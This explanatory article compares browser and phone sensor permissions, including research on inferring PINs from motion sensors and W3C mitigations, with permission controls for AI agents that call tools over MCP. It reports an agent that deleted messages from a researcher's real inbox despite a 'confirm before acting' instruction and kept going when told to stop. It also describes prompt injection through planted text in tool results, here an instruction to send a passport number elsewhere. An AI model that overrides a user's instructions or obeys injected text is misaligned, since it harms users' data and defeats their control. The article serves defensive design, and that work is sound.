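# Browser and phone sensor permissions as a model for controlling what AI agents may access

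## Permissions, prompts and agents that call tools

In computing, a permission is a rule on whether a program may use a resource, such as a camera or a folder of files, or take a kind of action, such as sending a message. Browsers enforce these rules for websites, and operating systems enforce them for phone apps. Their makers have spent well over a decade working out when software may access a user's location, microphone or contacts, and they have changed their approach more than once. Android, for example, began by listing an app's permissions at installation and later moved to prompting users when an app first tried to use a resource.

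An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act in several steps towards a goal. An agent that books a flight may need the traveller's name, date of birth and credit card, and someone has to decide which of these it may read and where it may send them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed that deployed agents such as ChatGPT adapt their permission models from conventional systems, and argued that these models suit agents poorly.

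### What a permission system has to settle

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, mainly as a way to limit the damage from an accident or error. In one of their examples, an airline divides authority between two clerks. The reservations clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, while the gate clerk may also print the list of everyone on the flight. The airline might withhold that list from the reservations clerk so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. Least privilege is easy to apply to a clerk with written duties, but it gives less guidance for a program that works out its own steps as it goes.

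To apply the principle, a permission system has to establish who is requesting access, what they want to access, how long the access should last, who decides whether to grant it, and what enforces the decision.

A platform must identify who is asking for access, because it has to attach its decision to some unit. Saltzer and Schroeder call this unit the principal and also treat it as the unit of accountability. On a phone, the principal is usually the app. A grant is a permission that somebody has given to a principal. Its scope is what it covers, such as one folder, one recipient, one action or one session, and it may allow reading but not writing. A grant also has a duration, after which the program must ask again.

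The user or the platform's maker may decide whether to allow access, or a rule written earlier may determine the outcome. Users usually decide through a consent prompt, a dialog that asks them to allow or refuse a request before it goes ahead. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that a person must follow before access and that leaves room for human judgment about whether the access is necessary. A consent prompt fits that description if the user actually makes that judgment.

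Habituation occurs when people see a prompt so often that they stop reading it and press whichever button dismisses it. Michael and Roesner (2026) note in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that users often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. A high approval rate does not prove habituation, since a user who approves everything may have read every request and found nothing wrong. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to include some requests that users should refuse.

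A permission differs from a request because the system enforces it. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the system to check every access to every object, and they were wary of saving time by reusing an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a case without enforcement. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but her instruction was only text that the model could fail to follow. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it did not stop when she told it to.

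### One request for a location

When someone first opens a weather site that shows a local forecast, the site's script calls getCurrentPosition, or watchPosition if it needs continuing updates. *Geolocation API* (2022), a web standard published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), specifies what the browser does next.

The browser first checks whether the document may use the feature. By default, the page and any frames embedded in it from the same site may use it, but an advertisement embedded from another company's server may do so only if the surrounding page explicitly allows it. If the page is in a hidden tab, the browser waits until the user brings it into view.

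W3C's *Permissions* (2025), a draft standard for the permission system that such browser features share, gives each permission one of three states: "granted", "denied" or "prompt". The browser looks up the state in a store of the user's past answers. It files each answer under the name of the feature and, by default, the site's origin, which is the combination of scheme (such as https), host and port that identifies a website to a browser. If the state is "granted" or "denied", the browser applies it without asking the user. If the state is "prompt", the usual starting state, the browser shows a dialog and stores the user's answer. W3C deliberately leaves the look of the dialog vague so that browser makers can experiment.

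If the user allows access, the browser obtains a position, perhaps from GPS or nearby Wi-Fi networks, and gives the script a latitude, a longitude and an estimate of the error in metres. If the user refuses, the script receives an error. According to PPC Land's *W3C updates Geolocation API standard*, which covers the March 2026 revision, the operating system on some platforms can block location even after the user has allowed it in the browser, and the script then receives the same error.

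The browser partly decides how long the grant lasts. W3C lets browsers offer grants that last a day, a week or indefinitely, but recommends that they prioritize grants for a single session, which might end when the user closes the tab. Even during the grant, a page that monitors the user's position receives updates only while it is visible. The user can also revoke the grant, and the browser then deletes the stored entry.

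The browser's rules cover all five matters fairly clearly, but the browser has no control over the coordinates once it has released them. W3C urges developers to use a location only for the task the user provided it for and to delete it afterwards, but acknowledges that neither the browser nor the standard can enforce this.

Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, helps to describe what browser permissions leave out. It holds that a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its context. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. A patient can properly tell a doctor about an illness, for example, but it would be wrong for the doctor to tell the patient's employer. A stored location grant records the recipient (the origin) and the kind of data,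 but not the purpose or anyone to whom the site later passes the data. The browser therefore stores the same kind of record for a site that shows a forecast as for one that sells the coordinates.

### One tool call by an agent

An agent acts by making tool calls, which are structured requests to run functions such as reading a file or sending an email. Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools offered by outside servers. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). By July 2026, MCP's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

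A user types a request for a flight to Chicago on Friday. The application that runs the agent, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls the host, is already connected to a travel company's server. The sequence below follows MCP's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that covers tool calls, with the flight added as an example.

1. The host requests a list of tools from the server. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the inputs. A check can sit here already: the server may return only those tools that the caller's existing grants cover, and a model has no ordinary way to call a tool that it never sees.
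2. The model reads the user's request together with the tool descriptions. It picks a tool, say a flight search, and writes the arguments: two cities and a date. Nothing has happened in the world yet, because the model has only produced a request.
3. The host now holds the request, with the tool's name and every argument in view, and can stop it before it leaves. Yan describes three common ways to decide at this point. The user can answer an approval prompt, which is a consent prompt for one agent action. An automated reviewer, a second model, can judge the action in the user's place. Or the host can apply a standing rule, an allow, ask or deny decision fixed before the agent acts.
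4. The server runs the function. It should check the caller's authority for itself, and it can also pause and send back a question. The database company Supabase plans to use this facility to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before going ahead.
5. The result returns to the host, which can inspect it before passing it to the model. The model reads the list of flights and chooses its next call, perhaps a booking with the traveller's name, date of birth and card number, and the sequence starts again from the second step.

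All of this can run inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. Those limits apply even if every check on the individual calls fails.

The specification's worked example is a weather lookup in which the model fills in "New York" as the location. An agent that has the user's city in memory can send it to a weather service as an ordinary argument. The browser's location check never runs, because nothing has called the function it guards. A city is less precise than GPS coordinates, but the user may still care about sharing it. Wu and colleagues suggest that some users would rather type in their departure city than have an agent infer it from the phone's GPS.

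The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also prescribes less than the web standards do. Browsers "must" carry out the standard procedure for requesting a permission. MCP only strongly recommends, with a "should", that there always be a human able to deny a tool call, and it mandates no particular form of user interaction. In a separate list of security principles, its maintainers go further and tell hosts to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool. They add that MCP cannot enforce this at the protocol level, so whether a prompt appears depends on whoever built the host.

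Attackers can also exploit the fifth step, in which the model reads what a tool has returned. Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or tool result that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The model receives the user's request and the tool's output as one body of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and data. A page of flight results could include an instruction to send the traveller's passport number to a given address. Tool descriptions carry a similar risk because outsiders write those too.

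An agent can take unwanted actions even when no attacker is involved. Wu and colleagues describe a reservation tool, possibly just a buggy one, that directs the agent to include a passport number for a domestic flight, where it isn't needed. The model may also misread a vague tool description and hand over more data than the tool requires. Overreach means any agent action that goes beyond the user's task, whatever the cause.

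### The analogy and its first strains

In this analogy, an agent is to its host what a website is to a browser or an app is to a phone. In each case, software that the user cannot fully inspect requests access to something of the user's, and the request must pass through a platform. If the analogy is close enough, agent designers can apply what browser and phone makers have learned about prompts, scopes and durations, and avoid repeating their mistakes.

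The developer of a phone app can mostly list in advance what the app will request, such as location for a map or the camera for a video call. Wu and colleagues point out that permissions at installation depend on this, and that an agent's needs often emerge only at run time, from the user's query and whatever the tools return. An app uses a handful of protected resources, whereas an agent may need several pieces of personal data to answer one query, so a prompt for each would interrupt the automation that the user wanted.

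An agent's requests are also harder to attribute. When a weather site requests a location, the site has chosen to run the code that asks, and the browser can treat the site's origin as responsible. When an agent calls a tool, the call may reflect the user's wishes, the model's own mistake or an instruction that a stranger planted in a web page. The host receives all three in the same form and with the same credentials. Michael and Roesner list the underlying problems: agents are nondeterministic, their range of actions is arbitrary, and they unavoidably mix instructions with data.

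A location prompt concerns one well-defined kind of data, but permission to send email covers both a note to a colleague and the disclosure of a medical record to a stranger. The two calls differ only in their arguments. One rule also will not suit every user. Michael and Roesner imagine a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. It would be too strict for a traveller who uses a specialist booking service and too loose for one who never wants to share those details.

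An agent's host can base permission decisions on more information than a browser can. A browser can detect that a site is requesting a location, but not what the site will do with it. An agent's host can inspect an email's recipient and content before it is sent, so it could in principle judge the flow of information much as contextual integrity requires. But someone or something has to judge each call, and the user may not be watching. The location standard withholds updates from pages that are out of sight, whereas people often give tasks to agents so that they can look away.

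Browsers and phones have used other approaches besides prompts. Platforms have limited background access, meaning access while the user is not using the program and often cannot see it, and have built buttons that grant access when the user taps them. For years, browsers also let any web page read a phone's motion sensors without asking permission.

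## Motion sensors that web pages could read without asking

Most phones contain an accelerometer, which measures changes in speed, and a gyroscope, which measures rotation. Phones use them to rotate the display when the user turns the phone, and games use them to respond to tilting. In the mid-2010s, browsers asked the user before giving a web page their location, but they sent motion readings dozens of times a second to any page that requested them. This is silent access, meaning access with no prompt beforehand and no visible sign while it happens.

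The gap began in W3C's draft standards. The draft for ambient light sensors kept readings away from background tabs and embedded frames, but the draft for motion and orientation had no section on security or privacy. Browser makers did limit how often pages received readings. In *TouchSignatures*, Mehrnezhad, Toreini and colleagues (2016) found that an app on a Nexus 5 could take 200 readings a second, while a page in Chrome on the same phone got 60 motion readings. On an iPhone 5, the limits were 100 for an app and 20 for a page. The lower rate looked like the minimum needed to control a game, and the researchers thought it might give a false sense of security.

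### How a tap leaves a trace

Tapping a phone's screen tilts the phone briefly, because the hand holding it yields slightly. A tap near the top left corner tilts it differently from one near the bottom right, because the force acts at a different point relative to the grip. The user won't normally notice the movement, but the sensors detect it. A browser reported it as twelve streams of numbers, three each for orientation, acceleration, acceleration including gravity, and rotation rate.

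To turn those streams into keystrokes, an attacker first records volunteers tapping known keys. A program subtracts each stream's starting value to reduce the effect of how someone holds the phone. It then reduces each stream to a few summary figures, such as its maximum, minimum, average and energy (the sum of the squared readings). A classifier learns which figures go with which key and can then label taps from other recordings.

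Mehrnezhad and colleagues tried this in two stages. They first recorded 880 touches by 11 people on an iPhone 5. Their classifier distinguished taps, holds, scrolls and the two directions of zoom with 87% accuracy, and identified the direction of a scroll with 62% accuracy. In the second stage, 12 people typed 25 four-digit PINs on each of two phones. The program identified a single digit on its first guess 70% of the time on the Nexus 5 and 56% of the time on the iPhone, compared with 10% by chance. Most of its mistakes were a neighbouring key or one in the same row or column, as expected if the signal comes from the tilt. The iPhone supplied only about 15 readings per keypress, so slowing the stream had weakened the attack but not prevented it.

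### Which pages could listen

Motion data is most useful to an attacker when a page can read the sensors while the user is typing somewhere else, since a page can already see what the user types into it. Mehrnezhad and colleagues therefore tested 20 combinations of browser and operating system versions from around the start of 2015. They placed a script that listened for sensor data in a frame embedded in another site's page, in a tab that the user had left, in a minimised browser, and in a browser on a locked phone.

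| Browser | Embedded frame | Another tab | Minimised | Locked phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android: Chrome, Firefox, Opera, Dolphin | yes | no | no | no |
| Android: UC Browser | yes | yes | no | no |
| Android: Yandex | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Android: Baidu, CM Browser, Photon, Maxthon, Boat, Next | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| iPhone: Safari | yes | no | no | yes |
| iPhone: Chrome, Dolphin, Maxthon, Yandex, Mercury | yes | yes | no | no |
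| iPhone: UC Browser | yes | no | yes | yes |
| iPhone: Baidu | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A "yes" for a minimised browser or a locked phone means the script received readings in at least one of the arrangements tested. Safari supplied readings on a locked phone only if the user was in the browser when the screen locked.

Every browser tested let a frame from another site read the motion sensors, so an advertisement from an unknown company, at the bottom of a page with a login form, could have recorded how the phone moved while the user filled in the form. The browsers differed on all the other tests, and Chrome behaved differently on the two systems. The standard contained no policy, so each browser maker had in effect set its own.

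Motion data from a locked phone could reveal calls and physical activity, even without machine learning. In a follow-up paper, *Stealing PINs via Mobile Sensors*, Mehrnezhad, Toreini and colleagues (2016) opened their page in the Maxthon browser on a Nexus 5, locked the screen and left the phone on a desk. They rang it four times, and the start and end of each call were visible in a plot of the acceleration data. Sitting, walking and slow running also produced visibly different traces.

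### Recovering a whole PIN

The follow-up paper's main experiment used a script named PINlogger.js to infer whole PINs. Ten seated university students and staff each typed a fixed set of 50 four-digit PINs five times into a web page in Chrome on a Nexus 5. The researchers threw out 12 mistyped entries, leaving 2,488. They trained a neural network on 70% of these, validated it on 15% and tested it on the remaining 15% (roughly 370 entries).

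The network's first guess was right for 74% of the test entries, rising to 86% within two guesses and 94% within three. Random guessing from the 50 PINs would be right 2% of the time on the first attempt and 6% within three.

These figures look stronger than they are because the network only had to pick among the 50 PINs it was trained on, out of 10,000 possible four-digit PINs. Mehrnezhad and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that people choose PINs unevenly, with 20 favourites such as 1234 accounting for around 27% of them. That is a fair point about real attackers, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the researchers chose their 50 PINs to spread the digits evenly.

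Another version of the test, without the closed set, is more informative. The network identified an individual digit within three guesses 92.06% of the time. Keeping three candidates for each of the four positions gives 3⁴ = 81 possible PINs, and the chance that the right one is among them is 0.9206⁴, or about 72%. Eighty-one random guesses would succeed 0.81% of the time. The network's first guess at a digit was right 70.75% of the time, and 0.7075⁴ is about 25%. So its first guess at an arbitrary PIN would succeed about a quarter of the time rather than three quarters, assuming that errors on the four digits are independent. That is still alarming, since a single random guess has a one in 10,000 chance of being right.

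The laboratory setting made the attack easier in other ways. Nobody was walking or on a bus. Participants entered PINs on the researchers' own active page, where the script could use an ordinary browser event to detect exactly when each tap began. A script in a hidden tab would first have to find the taps in the sensor stream, a step the researchers left for later. They also say the attack needs no training data from the victim, but they pooled the entries of all ten people for training and testing and describe no test on anyone whose entries were left out of training. PINlogger.js is good evidence that the readings contain information about the PIN, but weaker evidence of how often a thief would have obtained one.

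### The repairs of 2016

The browser makers and W3C accepted the findings. In March 2016, Apple changed Safari to suspend motion readings when a page is hidden. In April, Firefox limited the readings to the main page and frames from the same origin. W3C began drafting similar limits for its standard.

Neither browser added a prompt, so a page in full view could still read the sensors silently. Mehrnezhad and colleagues called the changes a temporary fix and also complained that the new rules broke legitimate uses. A fitness page, for example, has a good reason to count steps while its user reads something in another tab. In *Sensors for the web*, Shalamov and Pozdnyakov include fitness tracking, games and augmented reality among the uses that justify bringing sensors to web pages.

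Still, the repairs were well targeted. Stealing a PIN is worthwhile mainly from a hidden tab or a frame loaded from another site, and the two browsers had each closed one of those routes. Tracking remained possible because it also works from a page the user is looking at.

### What websites did with the readings

Small manufacturing flaws give each phone's sensors slightly different errors. A script that measures those errors may be able to recognise the phone on a later visit, even after the user has deleted the site's cookies. This is a form of fingerprinting, which means identifying a device by its characteristics. Older fingerprinting methods work less well on phones than on desktop computers. In *Smartphone Fingerprinting Via Motion Sensors*, Das, Borisov and colleagues (2016) studied whether motion sensors could make up for this on a large scale.

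In *The Web's Sixth Sense*, one of two large scans from 2018, Das, Acar and colleagues visited the 100,000 most popular websites that May and found scripts using motion, orientation, light or proximity sensors on 3,695 of them. They grouped the scripts by behaviour to work out what the readings were for. The largest group, 37% of the scripts, did tracking, analytics or fingerprinting. Another 18% distinguished real phones from bots. Only about 7% responded to the user tilting, turning or shaking the phone, presumably the use most people would expect, although those scripts tended to run on more popular sites. About a fifth fell into no clear group.

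Some scripts transmitted the readings they collected. Das and colleagues found one company's script sending data from all four kinds of sensor on 53 sites, including Reuters. Of the scripts that read motion sensors, 63% also fingerprinted the browser by other means, though this doesn't prove that the motion data went into the fingerprint. Tracker blockers gave users limited protection. Each of three popular blocklists covered only about 3% of the domains serving sensor scripts, although the lists covered a larger share of the most prominent scripts.

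In the other scan, reported in *The Seven Deadly Sins of the HTML5 WebAPI*, Diamantaris, Marcantoni and colleagues (2020) loaded 183,571 sites in Firefox on real Android phones and simulated about 30 seconds of swipes and taps on each. They found 5,313 sites (2.89%) using at least one mobile feature. That figure overstates silent access because it includes features that need permission, such as location. They found 4,582 sites (2.49%) making calls that needed no permission and that a user would not have noticed.

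The two scans took place in the same year, the second reached further down the popularity rankings, and they covered different features, so the difference between 3.7% and 2.89% does not show a trend. Both scans probably undercount. Diamantaris and colleagues checked their results against the raw data that Borisov (2018) released in *A Crawl of the Mobile Web Measuring Sensor Accesses* and found only 403 sites that both scans had flagged. They had also detected calls on 2,252 sites where the other team had recorded none.

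About 1.6% of the sites in the Android scan requested enough data for at least one attack described in the research literature, most often inferring what someone types. The figure does not show whether any site carried out such an attack. Outsiders can find it hard to tell innocent uses from hostile ones. Diamantaris and colleagues found 65 banking sites that used at least one mobile feature, and 24 of them gathered data suitable for fingerprinting a phone. A bank might well do this to check that a login comes from the customer's usual device. Sensor requests also came from yotube.com and goggle.com, two misspelled addresses that several security tools flagged as malicious.

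Diamantaris, Moustakas and colleagues reported in *This Sneaky Piggy Went to the Android Ad Market* that by 2021 iOS asked the user when a website tried to read motion sensors and blocked advertisements inside apps from reading them. Android let those advertisements read the sensors freely. To test whether the advertising business would stop such an advertisement, the researchers bought a campaign for one that accessed the sensors but collected nothing. The advertisement ran 13,000 times, and the campaign cost about €15. They also found a telecommunications company's advertisement that sent motion readings to an advertising verification firm without any action by the user, perhaps to detect fraud.

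Advertisements inside Android apps could also use any permissions the user had given the app. Someone who allowed an app to use the microphone therefore allowed its advertisers to use it too, although the permission prompt had named only the app.

The 2015 browser table is therefore out of date, at least for iPhones. The Android measurements are too old to show whether a current Android browser still gives motion readings to a visible page without asking. W3C has continued to revise the rules, and the latest version of its *Generic Sensor API* (2026), a common framework for exposing sensors to web pages, dates from May.

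### What a prompt could have told people

In the TouchSignatures paper, Mehrnezhad and colleagues proposed the obvious remedy, which was to ask users for permission to read motion data, as with location. Their mock-ups showed a dialog that let the user allow access always, only while using the page, or never. By the time of the PINlogger.js paper, they had doubts about this approach, partly because of what people had told them.

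For that paper, Mehrnezhad and colleagues interviewed 60 volunteers about 25 phone sensors. The researchers described a game left open in the background, with access to every sensor, while the phone's owner types a PIN into a banking app. The volunteers then rated their concern about each sensor, from "not concerned" to "extremely concerned". They worried more about the camera and microphone than about the motion sensors. People had heard of cameras being used to spy on them, but a few had never heard of a gyroscope. In the first group of 30, volunteers tended to worry more about the sensors they knew best (a rank correlation of 0.61).

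The volunteers' concern about the movement sensors stayed generally low even after the researchers had described every sensor and answered questions until everyone felt confident. Ignorance of the hardware therefore can't fully explain the low concern. One volunteer realized that these sensors might pick up the shaking as someone enters a PIN, but thought this too hard to do in practice and remained only "a little" concerned. Another, who had read some of the research papers, was extremely concerned.

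The descriptions explained what each sensor measures. The one for motion was "measures the acceleration and the rotation of the device", which is accurate and about as much as fits in a dialog. But it omits the risk, which is that someone could use acceleration data to infer a PIN. This is less of a problem for camera prompts, because most people know what a photograph of them would show.

The study was limited to questions about PINs and about an installed app rather than a web page. The volunteers had reason to fear the microphone. In the paper's comparison of attacks, the best first-guess result, 94%, came from a microphone combined with a gyroscope, though that attack needed training on the victim. But the evidence is fairly clear that the volunteers were wrong to think motion data harmless.

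Mehrnezhad and colleagues also had practical objections to a prompt. Many pages use the sensors for trivial things such as adjusting the layout when the phone turns, and if each one showed a dialog, users would soon stop paying attention. One volunteer already ignored permissions, saying, "I don't even review the permission list."

A motion prompt would still have done some good. Users would have learned when a page tried to read the motion sensor, and they don't need to know about PIN inference to find such a request odd on a news site. They would lose nothing by refusing. The prompt would have worked much less well where the request looks natural. A player who lets a racing game read the phone's tilt also gives it the data for a fingerprint, since both uses draw on the same stream and a yes-or-no answer can't separate them. On a banking site, most customers would probably trust the bank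 and press "allow".

The 2016 fixes required no action from users. When Safari stopped sending motion readings to hidden pages, it protected even people who had never heard of a gyroscope and would have made the wrong choice if asked for permission to use one. The browser could check whether a page was visible without knowing what the page's owner intended.

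## The conditions W3C standards put on sensor access

W3C has since added such protections to its standards, two of which cover a phone's motion sensors. The older one, whose current draft is W3C's *Device Orientation and Motion* (2026), defines the events that supplied the readings in the PIN experiments. All the major browser engines implement it. The newer Generic Sensor API sets a common pattern for accelerometers, gyroscopes, light sensors and others. Only Chromium, the open-source code on which Google builds Chrome, implements it.

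The Generic Sensor API may not last. In the May 2026 draft, W3C acknowledges that the makers of several browser engines have concerns about it, and does not expect it to become a finished standard without wider support. W3C's proposed *Devices and Sensors Working Group Charter* (2026) would have the group add new motion features only to the older standard, and discontinue the Generic Sensor API if no second engine shipped it within the charter's two-year term. The API is still worth examining because it puts more conditions on sensor readings than the older standard does and explains why.

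### Five checks before a reading reaches a page

W3C also considered attacks other than PIN theft. Accelerometer data can locate a phone to within about 200 metres without GPS, gyroscope readings can contain traces of speech, and a phone's movement can identify its owner by their walk. The Generic Sensor API guards against these attacks with five checks, which run at different times.

The first condition is that sensor functions are available only in a secure context, which in practice means a page that arrived over an encrypted connection. Otherwise, someone who controlled a café's Wi-Fi could insert a script into an unencrypted page and read the sensors as if they were the site. The check doesn't restrain the site itself, since a dishonest site can also use encryption.

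When a script creates a sensor object, the browser checks the permissions policy, which determines which frames may use the sensor. As with location, frames from other origins get no access by default, but the page's author can allow one by adding allow="accelerometer" to its iframe tag. The author can also send a header with the page that turns the sensor off, even for the page's own scripts.

The script must then start the sensor, which prompts the browser to check through the Permissions API whether access is "granted", "denied" or "prompt", the same three states as for location. A sensor that combines several others needs permission for each of them. For example, a sensor that reports which way the phone faces relative to the Earth needs permission for the magnetometer as well as the motion sensors, because its output reveals what the magnetometer measured. If the user later revokes a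 permission, the browser stops the sensor and sends the script an error.

The remaining two checks apply to every reading. The page must be visible, and the document requesting the readings must have the same origin as the document that has focus, which is the one receiving what the user types. If the origins differ, the browser withholds the readings. W3C gives the example of a game that takes payment through a frame from another company. While the player types card details into that frame, the game receives no motion data.

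Browser makers had considered this remedy years before the attacks on PINs in web pages. In *WebAPI Security Discussion*, a Mozilla mailing list thread, Adamski (2012) suggested giving sensor data only to top-level pages that have focus. Jonas Sicking noted that Firefox was supplying readings even to pages without focus, and thought Mozilla should fix this. In reply, Paul Theriault mentioned papers on stealing passwords with accelerometers. Firefox restricted the readings in 2016, nearly four years later.

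### An advertisement that asks for the accelerometer

Suppose a reader opens a news site in Chrome on an Android phone. The page contains an ad in a frame loaded from another company's server, and the ad's script tries to create an accelerometer object.

If either the news page or the advertisement was loaded without encryption, the browser does not make the sensor function available to the script. Normally both are encrypted, so the browser next checks the permissions policy. It refuses the request because the advertisement's frame comes from a different origin and the news site has not made an exception for it. The script gets an error, and the reader never sees a permission prompt.

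If the publisher instead sells an advertisement with a picture of a car that turns as the reader tilts the phone, and adds the exception to its frame, the script can create the sensor object and start it. Chrome grants the permission by default and shows no dialog. But while the reader is scrolling through the article, the news page has focus and the advertisement receives no readings. They begin when the reader taps the car. If the reader then taps the news site's password field, focus returns to the news page and the readings stop before the first keystroke. They also stop if the reader switches to another tab.

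The focus test therefore protects the password even though the publisher, the browser's default and the reader have all allowed the advertisement to use the sensor. The advertisement can still measure the sensor's flaws while the reader plays with the car, and those measurements are enough to fingerprint the device.

An advertiser could avoid the focus test by using the older motion events. Before delivering one, the browser checks the permissions policy, the permission state and visibility, but W3C's steps don't include a focus test. If the publisher had allowed the frame to use both the accelerometer and the gyroscope, a visible advertisement could keep receiving readings while the reader typed a password into the page around it. For the same reason, the game in W3C's example can receive motion readings during a payment.

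The publisher could also paste the advertiser's script into the news page without a frame. The browser treats that script as part of the news site, so it passes every check that the site passes. This is a weakness of granting permission by origin, and Chrome's developers have begun to work around it for other kinds of data. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), a notice about Selective Permissions Intervention, describes how Chrome 146 stops advertising scripts from using permissions the user gave the site. Chrome identifies those scripts from a list of advertising addresses, and also marks any script that a listed script loads.

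The feature covers location, the camera, the microphone, the clipboard, screen capture, Bluetooth, USB and serial ports, but not motion sensors. In Chromium's measurements, it blocked a location request on 0.027% of page loads and a Bluetooth call on 0.372%. The Bluetooth calls came from scripts fingerprinting the browser. For each type of call, Josh Karlin, who proposed the feature, checked the 20 sites with the most blocked calls and found nothing broken.

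### Limits on the readings themselves

A page that passes all five checks may still misuse what it receives, so W3C also describes ways to make the readings less revealing.

A browser can cap the sampling frequency, or how often it collects a reading from the phone. A stream of 60 readings a second can faithfully represent only vibrations slower than 30 a second. That excludes the pitch of a human voice, although faster vibrations can still leave distorted traces. A cap is less useful against PIN theft, since about 15 readings per keypress gave the attack enough data on an iPhone.

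Alternatively, the browser can collect readings quickly but pass on only some of them. This suits a game that needs fresh readings but not many of them. It is bad for programs that smooth the data with a filter, because they need the readings the browser leaves out.

The browser can also supply coarser values. The older W3C standard requires browsers to do this, limiting acceleration to steps of 0.1 metres per second squared, orientation to 0.1 degrees and rotation to 0.1 degrees per second. This is mainly to hinder fingerprinting, because fine detail in the readings can reveal the factory calibration of a phone's sensors.

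Rounding alone can reveal a sensor reading much more precisely than intended. If the true acceleration drifts from 0.149 to 0.151, the rounded value jumps from 0.1 to 0.2, and a script can use the jump to work out that the true value has just crossed 0.15. A browser can prevent this by also ignoring any new reading that differs too little from the last one. Without rounding, however, the readings that got through would carry their full precision, so W3C recommends considering the two measures together.

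W3C advises against using random noise to hide detail because an attacker can easily filter it out. A script can average the readings, and averaging *n* independent readings reduces the typical random error by a factor of √*n*. A phone that lies on a table for ten seconds at 60 readings a second supplies 600 readings, so averaging shrinks the noise by a factor of about 24, while the fixed error that identifies the phone remains. Averaging works less well on a single tap because it is so brief, but an attacker may collect readings from the same person entering the same PIN many times.

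As a last resort, the browser can briefly turn a sensor off, for example while the user enters a password on another site or in another app. The site reading the sensor has little legitimate use for the data at that moment.

W3C leaves many of the limits on sensor access to browser makers. The Generic Sensor API requires browsers to implement the mitigations, but it lists frequency caps and coarser values as measures they "may" adopt for each type of sensor. In October 2019, someone opened an issue in W3C's public tracker asking that the standard include mandatory privacy protections, and the 2026 draft still refers to that discussion as unfinished. The older standard also has no fixed frequency cap, because its editors want more experience before they choose a number.

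### When "granted" does not mean that anyone agreed

The Permissions API check does not require browsers to ask the user, because W3C leaves the user interface to the browser. Kostiainen (2019), a chair of the W3C group responsible for these standards, pointed to a note in the Generic Sensor API that allowed for "explicit or implicit user consenting". The group had decided to let browser makers experiment with how they obtain permission.

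Chromium's developers used that freedom in March 2019, when they added what Kostiainen called an "ask for forgiveness" interface, which he judged to conform to the standard. According to gHacks' *Google adds Sensor permission controls to Chrome*, Chrome gained a setting that let users block motion and light sensors for one site or for all sites. Sites could read these sensors by default, whereas Chrome asked users before giving a site access to the camera or microphone.

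Cáceres (2021), now an editor of the older motion standard, tried several sensor demonstrations on an Android phone and found that they all ran without a prompt. There also seemed to be no way to turn the sensors off in the phone's site settings. Cáceres asked whether these permissions are needed at all if the browser grants them to everyone.

At the time, W3C defined a "powerful feature" as one that needs express permission, but a site could meet that requirement through either the user's choice or "criteria that is equivalent to a permission grant". Kostiainen (2021) suggested that the conditions for exposing a sensor reading could serve as those criteria. A page might then have permission automatically because it was visible and had focus, even if nobody had asked the user.

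A permission that the browser grants automatically is still a rule that the platform enforces and the user can revoke. But the state "granted" means only that the browser will supply readings. It doesn't show a script, or an auditor who later inspects the stored state, whether a person agreed to this.

### Chrome and Safari in 2026

Safari on iOS sends a page no motion or orientation events until the page calls requestPermission, according to Chromium's June 2026 *Intent to Ship* notice for its own version of the function. If the user has not yet decided whether to allow access, the older standard requires the browser to reject the call unless the user has just interacted with the page, for example by tapping a button. A page therefore cannot open the permission dialog as it loads.

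Safari's arrangement has not always worked for frames. In *REGRESSION (iOS 26): Motion permissions not propagating to iFrames*, a user named evan (2025) reported that the system showed its dialog when a frame asked for motion data, but the frame received no events after the user accepted. Earlier versions of iOS did not have this fault. It did not compromise privacy, since it withheld data from the frame.

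Chrome now has the same function but a different default. Google's *Chrome 151* (2026) lists requestPermission among the changes in the 28 July release. According to Chromium's notice, the sensor setting is gaining an Ask option alongside Allow and Block. The default remains Allow for now, so calling the function has no effect for users who have never changed the setting. In a second phase, for which the notice gives no date, Chrome would ask by default, and pages would receive no motion events until they called the function.

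That second phase, in which Chromium would start prompting, was already planned when *Intent to Prototype* (Kubo da Costa, 2022) proposed adding the function. *Intent to Ship* (Kubo da Costa, 2023) described the function as part of a "long-term plan". The delay is understandable, since sites that have read the sensors freely for over a decade would stop working until their owners rewrote them.

Other products that use Chromium's code vary in whether they let websites use sensors. According to Microsoft's documentation for administrators of its Edge browser, websites can use sensors unless someone changes the setting. Android apps can display web pages through a component called WebView, where Chromium always returns "granted" for sensor permission. In a reply to a user in *Device motion data (accelerometer/gyro) not available on Android*, the browser company Brave explained that it had disabled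 the sensors for all sites because trackers could use them.

A web racing game's access to sensor data can depend on the phone's browser. Safari requires the user's permission, Chrome provides the data without any action from the user, and Brave blocks it even if the user wants to share it.

### Battery levels and room lighting

Motion sensors at least have popular uses that need detailed data. The case for detail is weaker for a phone's battery and light sensor.

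The Battery Status API lets a page read the battery's charge and the time until it is full or empty, so a site can, for example, do less work when the battery is low. Olejnik (2016), in *Report on Sensors APIs*, warned that these numbers together could identify a device for a short time. If two sites read the same unusual combination of charge and remaining time within a few seconds, they are probably reading it from the same device. Olejnik proposed replacing the hundred possible charge levels with seven, from full to empty. Many more devices would then share each value, and a site could still tell that a battery was low.

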